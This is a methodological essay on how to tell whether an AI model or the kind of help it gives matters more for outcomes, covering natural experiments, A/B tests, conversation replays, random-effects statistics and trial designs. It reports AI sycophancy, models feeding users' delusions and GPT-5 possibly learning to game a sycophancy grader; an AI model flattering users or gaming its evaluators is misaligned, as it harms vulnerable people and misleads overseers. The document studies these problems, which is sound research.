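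A change of model version can serve as a natural experiment, in which people move from one condition to another without a researcher arranging it. If a company replaces a model for everyone at once, users can't choose which version they use. But this compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have been an unusually good natural experiment. It rolled out over two days and was gone within a week, so users and their problems had little time to change. The rollback should also have restored the old behaviour, which would make coincidence an unlikely explanation for any change.

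But nobody published rates of sycophancy from before, during and after the update. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had looked at users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model, and all of these seemed good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

Even with better measurements, the cause within the model would have been unclear. The update combined a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed. The company also changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old model on Monday, so for a short time users had the sycophantic model with instructions meant to correct it.

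### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

When OpenAI prepared to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is the best evidence of a model effect in ordinary use, because neither the passage of time nor users' choice of model should explain the difference.

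The result is preliminary, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to get good scores from the grader. The tests measured replies rather than benefits to users, and in the three-week trial described earlier, a non-sycophantic AI helped people little more than a sycophantic one.

An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a difference of similar size. A simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website. Human graders found three times as much harmful behaviour per reply, weighted by severity, from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. But GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface that researchers normally use as it did on the website. When Kirgis and colleagues tested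 the same interface two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. The table shows how much less often the updated model's replies fell short of the company's standards. The first two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, and the last with GPT-4o. The automated figures are the fall in the failure rate, calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

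| Topic | Real conversations | Automated test of hard cases | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The figures don't fit together well. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would make the total reduction about 74%, but clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. The clinicians were rating deliberately difficult conversations, and pairs of them agreed on only 71–77% of replies, so the measured improvement depends heavily on which conversations are rated and who rates them.

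The fall seen in real conversations also can't all be credited to the model. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall to the new model and additional safeguards together.

### Comparing topics with versions

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on 13 tests, each covering one type of sensitive or prohibited content. The scores are the percentage of replies that didn't break OpenAI's rules. On the two new tests, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. On the other eleven, which included hate, extremism and self-harm, the average rose only from 81.0% to 86.4%.

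Dividing up the variance in these average scores gives opposite answers for different sets of tests:

| Tests | Topic | Version | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, emotional reliance and two on self-harm | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| All eleven except mental health and emotional reliance | 84% | 11% | 5% |

The version matters most on the topics that OpenAI set out to improve. OpenAI built the two new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low score for the August version and exaggerated the improvement. The differences between topics also partly reflect how hard OpenAI made each test.

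Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, a smaller difference than the nearly fourfold gap between relationships and other topics. But the topic rates come from a random sample, while the version comparison comes from a stress test. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This makes it harder for the new model to improve. However, if some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, selecting its failures would make Opus 4.6 look worse than it is.

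Anthropic had trained the newer model on invented conversations based on these failures, but it doesn't claim that this caused the improvement, since many other things changed between the two versions. Sycophancy also fell on topics other than relationships, which suggests that the change affected the model's general character.

In ordinary use, a change of model version or of topic can change the rate of sycophancy severalfold. GPT-5's reductions of 69% and 75% mean that GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often, which is close to the difference between Claude's rates on relationships and on other topics. The comparison is very rough because the companies used different graders and different conversations.

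### A rise with no clear cause

Claude's history shows how hard it is to interpret a change over time without an A/B test. *Who's in Charge?* also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that could weaken users' autonomy became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The new models may have contributed, but a new model alone should produce a sudden jump, and the increase continued over several months. People also began to discuss riskier topics more often, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would send in complaints about mistakes,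 and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

Users' reactions are a poor substitute for measuring the advice. *Who's in Charge?* found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations that could weaken their autonomy. In *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), the positivity score of users' online comments fell from 0.479 to 0.435 after the release of GPT-5, the model with reduced sycophancy. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied an online community for people with AI partners, looking for both a sudden jump and a change in trend around the same release. This design is better than comparing two averages, but like the previous study, it measured what people posted rather than how they were doing.

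### How people and models find each other

Lonely people may choose a model known for its kindness, which would make its advice look worse in records of real use than it is. This could still happen after GPT-5 came out, because paying users could select GPT-4o, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

The company's software may also choose the model. GPT-5 was a system of several models, with a router that picked one partly by the type of conversation. Sending sensitive conversations to safer models is sensible, but those models then get the hardest cases, so raw rates of bad outcomes could make the safest model look like the most dangerous one.

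A model's manner can affect what people ask for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined posts on a large forum about ChatGPT. Mental health accounted for 14% of posts about ChatGPT's positive impact before GPT-4o came out and 41% afterwards, while productivity stayed at 23%. GPT-4o's warmth may have encouraged people to confide in it, but using AI for personal problems was becoming more common anyway.

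People may express themselves differently when they switch to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Their wording was fairly stable with GPT-3.5 but changed noticeably in their first sessions with GPT-4. These people chose to try the new model, so some may have switched because they already wanted to do something different.

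Patients in routine care aren't randomly assigned to therapists either, but researchers can adjust for how distressed each patient was at the start. Chat records usually include no measure of distress at the start or the end. An analyst could estimate starting distress from the user's first message, but later messages may reflect the model's influence.

The records of people who have been harmed are even harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the conversations and GPT-5 for 11.8%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous, because the sample included only people who reported harm, and we don't know how much similar people used each model without harm. Moore and colleagues say they have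 too little data to compare the two models. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into new conversations, so the user helped create the harmful character.

Because the companies hold nearly all the records, Moore and colleagues had to find volunteers. They ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Until that happens, outsiders mostly depend on percentages that companies publish about their own products.

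### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can avoid the effect of users choosing their own model by giving a new model conversations that people had with an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. This is close to a crossed design that uses real users' requests.

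After the new model's release, the same method can separate the effect of the model from the effect of changes in what people talk about. If $r(\text{model}, \text{conversations})$ is the rate of bad replies, then

$$\frac{r(\text{new}, \text{new})}{r(\text{old}, \text{old})} = \frac{r(\text{new}, \text{old})}{r(\text{old}, \text{old})} \times \frac{r(\text{new}, \text{new})}{r(\text{new}, \text{old})}$$

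The first fraction on the right shows the effect of changing only the model, and the second shows the effect of changing only the conversations. Suppose bad replies double from 10 to 20 per 100,000 after a release, but the new model produces only 15 per 100,000 when tested on the old conversations. The change of model then multiplied the rate by 1.5 (15/10), and the change in conversations multiplied it by about 1.33 (20/15).

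Williams and colleagues studied 20 types of misbehaviour in the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The change in conversations altered the rate of any one type by a factor of about 2.5 at most. GPT-5.4's real rates differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the types. Larger errors in the predictions came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product. For one fault, using a search tool as a calculator, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

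The method replaces only one reply and keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it misses any gradual effect of a model's character, such as encouraging someone to confide more or become more certain of a false belief.

Outsiders can try the same thing with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. For each type of misbehaviour, they compared the models' ranking in the replays with their ranking in real ChatGPT use, and the average correlation was 0.57. They also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies, which private records don't allow because companies can't share them with each other. But the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample have only one or two user messages, so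 they are a poor substitute for the long personal conversations in which a model's character may matter most.

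## Study designs that could separate the two influences

Replaying a conversation with a new model shows how the replies would change, but not whether the person would have been better off. Finding that out requires following people over time, and most studies that do so test one model and mistakenly draw conclusions about AI in general.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who all used Character.AI, but its title links AI companionship in general to lower well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had its chatbot group talk only to Replika. Each result could hold for companion chatbots in general or only for one company's product. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology research, gives the example of an anchoring effect, in which a number mentioned earlier biases a later judgment,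 that appears in GPT-4 but disappears in Claude and Llama.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) studies what models know about 300 writing systems. It originally used only Claude, so a mistake could have been peculiar to Claude or common to all current models. Extending the study to four models showed that they tended to make the same kinds of mistakes.

### The same mistake in therapy research

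In 1978 Colin Martindale reviewed 33 studies of psychological treatments and found that researchers rarely allowed for differences between therapists. He called this the therapist-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 article by Herbert Clark about psychologists who tested a few words and generalised to a whole language. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to the questions in an AI maths test.

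A factor is fixed if the researcher wants to know only about the particular items in the study, and random if those items stand for a larger group. A trial of two therapies usually treats the therapies as fixed and the patients as random, because it is meant to help future patients. Martindale argued that therapists should be treated as random too, because future patients will mostly see other therapists.

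Simulations by Crits-Christoph and Mintz showed how often nested trials produce false positives when the analysis ignores differences between therapists. Crossed trials had almost the same problem. If therapists differ in which treatment they deliver better, a trial with few therapists can easily include several who happen to be better at the same treatment. The right test therefore compares the average difference between treatments with how much that difference varies from therapist to therapist.

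In 32 of the 114 studies that had several therapists, researchers first tested for therapist effects and ignored the therapists if the result wasn't significant, usually at the 5% level. That test wasn't strict enough, because small trials often miss real differences between therapists. Crits-Christoph and Mintz therefore recommend ignoring therapists only if the p-value is above 0.2 or 0.3. Only four of the 114 studies met that standard or treated therapists as a random factor.

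In 2003 Matthias Siemer and Jutta Joormann argued that therapists should be treated as a fixed factor, because trials rarely draw them at random from a larger group and treating them as random makes real differences between treatments harder to detect. Ronald Serlin, Bruce Wampold and Joel Levin replied that researchers want conclusions that hold for other therapists, so they have to accept the extra uncertainty. Crits-Christoph, Tu and Gallop (2003), in *Therapists as Fixed Versus Random Effects*, also rejected Siemer and Joormann's view, but thought researchers could leave therapists out of the analysis if they had standardised the treatment well and preliminary tests showed differences between therapists close to zero.

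### When models are a list and when they are a sample

Suppose a trial compares asking questions before giving advice with giving advice immediately, using five models and thousands of users per model. Asking first scores 6, 5, 4 and 3 points higher with four of the models and 3 points lower with the fifth. The average advantage is 3 points, and with so many users it is nearly exact for these five models. But the five results have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the average advantage across all similar models could be anywhere from −1.4 to 7.4 points. Adding users would make the estimate for these five models more precise but would not narrow the range for all similar models.

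An analysis should treat models as fixed effects when the question is about a particular list, such as the three models a hospital can buy or the old and new versions of one product. It should treat them as random effects when the conclusion is about AI advice in general or about models that nobody has tested yet. Asking whether the model matters more than the kind of help usually calls for random effects, because the answer is meant to apply beyond the models tested.

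Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues for treating models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and don't usually want to generalise to a population of models. That makes sense for AI judges, which are tools for a particular job, but less sense for advice, where the models studied will probably be out of date before the results appear. Treating models as random allows for the differences already visible between them, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, since next year's models may differ from all of this year's.

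Researchers can analyse the same data twice, treating the models first as the only ones of interest and then as a sample from a larger group. In a simulated example by Kishore, a panel of three AI raters had a reliability of 0.98 under the first approach and 0.93 under the second. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analyses treating its six models as a sample, and the main effect remained very clear. But the new analysis let only the models' overall scores vary, not the size of the effect, so it didn't test whether the effect would hold in other models.

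A study can also treat its requests as a complete list or as a sample from a larger set. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a test's own questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. A trial with only two requests, such as help with sleep and help with a break-up, likewise can't show much about advice in general.

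### Why the number of models limits the answer

Even with unlimited users, a study of a few models gives a very imprecise estimate of how much models differ. If $s^2$ is the variance between the average outcomes of $n$ models, the 95% interval for the true variance $\sigma^2$ among all such models is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \;\le\; \sigma^2 \;\le\; \frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

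The two values of $\chi^2$ come from standard statistical tables and depend only on the number of models. For three models they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval runs from 0.27 (2/7.38) to about 39 (2/0.051) times the estimate. The calculation assumes that model effects follow a normal distribution and that each model's average is exact. The last column of the table applies the intervals to a study that estimates the model's share of the variance at 5%.

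| Models | True variance, as a multiple of the estimate | True share, if the estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 | 1% to 68% |
| 9 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 2% to 16% |
| 12 | 0.50 to 2.9 | 3% to 13% |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 3% to 9% |

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults either discussed other people's dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed AI-generated reply. A trial like this can test whether talking to these three models affects people's values, but not how much the choice of model usually matters.

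Published intervals can understate this uncertainty. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues gave an interval of only 40.25% to 41.60% for the model's share of the variance in originality. They calculated it by resampling the answers while keeping the same twelve models, so it reflects how precisely they measured those twelve. For models in general, the formula above gives an interval of roughly 26% to 67%.

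The models in a study may also be too alike to count as separate examples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or underlying design, and between more accurate models, even from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models among the 15 it tested.

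Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13). At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6 (1/0.391). *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations.

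These figures don't apply directly to a trial of advice, because a mistake that every model makes reduces the value of a majority vote but doesn't hide differences between models. A trial effectively has fewer models if those from the same developer have similar effects on users. Suppose a trial uses three models from each of four developers, and the effects of models from the same developer correlate at 0.5. The twelve models then count as about 12/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or six, independent models. None of the trials described so far measured this correlation, so it is safer to use one model from each of many developers than many models from a few.

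### A crossed trial with people's own problems

The most direct design is a crossed randomised trial. Researchers first choose the models by a fixed rule, such as the most used model from each of twelve developers. Each participant lists three problems they would like help with. The researchers pick one at random, randomly assign the participant a model and a method of helping, and ask a month later how the problem is going. Choosing from the participant's own list gives researchers some control over the request without making anyone pretend to have a problem.

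Some participants should list a problem but talk about something else. People who ask about a divorce may be doing worse after a month than people who ask about sleep, whatever advice they get. Comparing each group with people who listed the same problem but didn't discuss it shows which problems the advice made a difference for.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a trial with much of this structure. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models and one of twelve policy topics, and a quarter of the participants chatted about travel instead. After adjustment for the number of tests, the models didn't differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs about any topic. Participants did rate the models differently, with GPT-5 well below most of the others. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so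 the tests could have missed fairly large differences. The researchers also measured beliefs right after the conversation, and participants hadn't asked for help with a problem.

The main weakness of this design is that people drop out before the delayed outcomes are measured. Only 37% of the Character.AI users answered the second survey about a year later. If people given a blunt model are more likely to leave, those who remain are no longer comparable with the other groups, despite the randomisation.

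Another problem in therapy trials is that therapists who deliver several treatments may believe in one more than the others, or mix techniques from one into another. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, found 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered several treatments, and only one had measured which treatment the therapists believed in. In trials that didn't control for this, the researchers' preferences strongly predicted which treatment did better.

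Post-training may make an AI model better at one method than another, which is a real interaction that the trial should measure. But if researchers have spent weeks refining one method's instructions on one of the models, that combination has an unfair advantage. It would be fairer for supporters of each method to spend the same amount of time writing its instructions, using models that aren't in the trial.

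### Changing the model for the same person

People differ so much that a trial needs many participants to detect a small difference between models. Having each person try several models removes most of that variation. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), each participant talked to four models for five minutes each, in random order, and rated each model's empathy. To study the kind of help as well, a trial could have each participant talk to two models, with each model using two methods.

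If half the variance in ratings comes from stable differences between people, a study in which each participant talks to both models needs only a quarter as many participants as one that assigns each person to a single model. But the effects of the first conversation carry over into the second. Someone who takes the first model's advice and apologises to a friend can't start again with the second model. This design can therefore measure immediate reactions, such as feeling understood, but not whether someone's life improves.

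Researchers could also let a person begin a conversation with one model, then randomly choose after five messages which model writes the remaining replies. The person, the request and the conversation so far are the same whichever model takes over, so any average difference afterwards comes from the new model. Repeating this with several kinds of request would show whether the best model to take over depends on the request.

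Studies should also vary which model participants use first. If people who began with a warm model still confide more after switching to a colder one, the first model has had a lasting effect.

This design probably underestimates differences between models, because a new model may continue in the old one's manner. SIM-VAIL's rewriting experiments showed that the text already in a conversation influences models. Participants need to agree beforehand that the model may change. A model that is unsafe with distressed people shouldn't take over their conversations.

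### Changing one trait in several models

Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors to change the warmth of one model. A larger study could change warmth in six models from different developers and give each version to people with a range of requests. The same steering strength may affect some models more than others, so researchers should first adjust it until human raters see the same change in warmth in each.

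Giving all six models the same warmth would test whether warmth explains why some get better results. If it does, the differences between them should shrink. Warmth might also help people who want reassurance but harm people who want a decision, and a study would need to include both kinds of request to detect this.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) is a small step in this direction. It randomly assigned 133 people to one of four topics, from biology to relationship advice, and varied either the chatbot's warmth and competence or two forms of empathy. But each topic had only about 33 people, and they rated the chatbot during the conversation.

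The main weakness of steering is that a steering vector can change more than one trait. For example, the warmer versions of Llama also became more sycophantic. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers have only for open models.

### Replacing a model in stages

A company that is about to replace its model can randomly divide its users into groups and switch one group each week. If the new model changes outcomes, each group's results should change in the week it switches, whereas a change in the problems people bring, perhaps because of exams or holidays, should affect every group's results in the same week.

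A company can compare two models during an ordinary release by giving some users the new model earlier than others, since everyone gets it eventually. To study the kind of help too, analysts should group users by what they asked about before the switch, because the new model may affect what people ask afterwards.

The comparison depends on the models staying the same between switches. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, points out that a provider can change how a system runs without changing its version number, and recommends checking for drift by comparing answers from separate periods. Asking the same test questions every day would provide the data for that check.

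Staged replacement is the best way to learn about real use, but it compares only two models, which usually differ in many ways. Even a perfect study of the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 couldn't have shown whether reduced sycophancy or greater knowledge caused any difference in results.

### Removing one step from a method

The last design is a component study repeated with several models. Researchers remove one step, such as asking what the person has already tried, from a method of helping. If the step helps, people should do worse without it whichever model they use. If it helps only with some models, the others may already do something else that serves the same purpose.

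A study has to vary the kind of help and the model separately. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which one group could also get counselling. The researchers had to retrain the counselling model during the trial, so that group's results combine the effects of two versions.

A model may still ask a question after the instruction to ask it is deleted, and forbidding the question may make the model seem curt. Researchers could test all three versions (with the instruction, without it and with a ban) and count how often the model asks the question.

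The table shows what each design should find in the three cases.

| Design | The model matters most | The kind of help matters most | They interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed trial | Some models get better results with every method and request | Some methods or requests get better results with every model | The best model depends on the method or request |
| Several models per person | Ratings change mainly when the model changes | Ratings change mainly when the method changes | The preferred model depends on the method |
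| New model partway through | Results depend on which model takes over | Results depend on the request, whichever model takes over | The best model to take over depends on the request |
| Steering several models | The trait has a similar effect with every request | Results differ between requests, and steering changes little | The trait helps with some requests and harms with others |
| Staged replacement | Each group's results change when it switches | Results follow what people ask about and don't change at the switch | Results change at the switch only for some requests |
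| Removing a step | Models differ by the same amount with or without the step | People do worse without the step, whichever model they have | People do worse without the step only with some models |

### A worked plan

Generalizability theory helps researchers decide how many models, requests and users a study needs. Psychologists developed it for test scores, to work out how far a result would hold under other equally acceptable conditions. Researchers first run a pilot study to estimate how much variation comes from each source, then use those estimates to predict the precision of larger studies before paying for them.

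Kishore's simulated example shows why it is useful to vary both the model and the prompt. When one AI model rated the same texts repeatedly with the same prompt, its scores agreed at about 0.93. Allowing for other acceptable models and prompts reduced the reliability of a single rating to 0.74. Averaging five ratings from the same model and prompt raised it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

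Messing found a similar pattern in real safety ratings. Using three prompts and three AI judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and repeating everything eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

No fixed number of repetitions suits every study. Żatuchin, who works for a company that uses the method commercially, originally recommended standard numbers but withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, five repetitions gave a reliability of 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of one question. Żatuchin now recommends calculating the number from a pilot study.

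Suppose a team wants to know whether models should ask questions before giving advice or advise immediately. The team measures how well things are going with the person's problem a month later, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 (the numbers here are invented). It runs a pilot with several models and requests to estimate how much the advantage of asking first varies.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
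|---|---|---|
| Advantage of asking first, between models | 4 | 2 |
| Advantage of asking first, between requests | 9 | 3 |
| Advantage of asking first, particular to a model and request | 4 | 2 |
| Outcomes between users, including chance | 400 | 20 |

With $M$ models, $R$ requests and $N$ users, half on each method, the standard error of the average advantage is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4}{M} + \frac{9}{R} + \frac{4}{MR} + \frac{4 \times 400}{N}}$$

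The 400 is multiplied by 4 because each method has only half the users and the error in both averages affects the difference. For 3 models, 4 requests and 4,800 users, the terms are 1.33, 2.25, 0.33 and 0.33. They add up to 4.25, so the standard error is 2.1 points.

| Models | Requests | Users | Users per model and request | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4,800 | 400 | 2.1 |
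| 3 | 4 | 48,000 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 4,800 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 4,800 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 40 | 4,800 | 10 | 0.95 |

Recruiting ten times as many users would barely improve the smallest design. Spreading the original 4,800 users over 12 models and 40 requests would more than halve the error, although each pairing of model and request would have only ten users.

Repeated conversations help less. If 100 of the 400 comes from chance differences between conversations with the same person, having four conversations per person instead of one would reduce the 400 to 325. The error in the last row would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92 points.

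The team should therefore choose the last row. A pilot gives only rough estimates of the variances, so the team should also check how the error changes if they are wrong. Doubling the variance between models, for example, raises the error from 0.95 to 1.1 points, which is still acceptable. If a quarter of participants are likely to drop out within a month, the team needs to recruit 6,400 to end up with 4,800.

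The plan would estimate the differences between models much less precisely. Suppose the true standard deviation of the model effects is 3 points. A good model (one standard deviation above average) and a poor one (one below) would then be 6 points apart. With 400 users per model, the random error in each model's average is only about 1 point. But because there are only 12 models, the interval for the 6-point gap would still run from about 4 to 11 points.

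### Results that would count for each view

Before seeing the data, the team should decide which results would support each view. It should also choose the models, requests, methods and outcome measure by then, because picking very different models but similar methods would make the model look more important. The two methods could be, for example, the most common ones in existing advice apps.

These rules would suit the plan above, if 3 points is the smallest difference that matters to users:

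- The model matters more if the whole interval for the gap between a good and a poor model is above the interval for the difference between methods.
- The method matters more if the whole interval for the difference between methods is above the interval for the gap between models.
- The two interact if choosing the best method separately for each model, using half the requests, gives better results on the other half than using one method for all models.
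- Neither matters much if both intervals are below 3 points and there is no sign of an interaction.
- Any other result leaves the question open.

The last outcome is quite likely. If the trial found a 6-point gap between models, the difference between methods would have to be below about 2 points or above about 13 to give a clear answer. Using 30 models with the same number of users would change these limits only to about 3 and 10. The test for an interaction is also weak, because each model has too few users to show reliably which method suits it. The trial would probably miss an interaction as small as the one in the pilot.

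These rules cover only the method. A trial that also measures the influence of the request needs a control group for each problem, as described above, so that researchers can compare how much the benefit of advice varies between requests with how much it varies between models.
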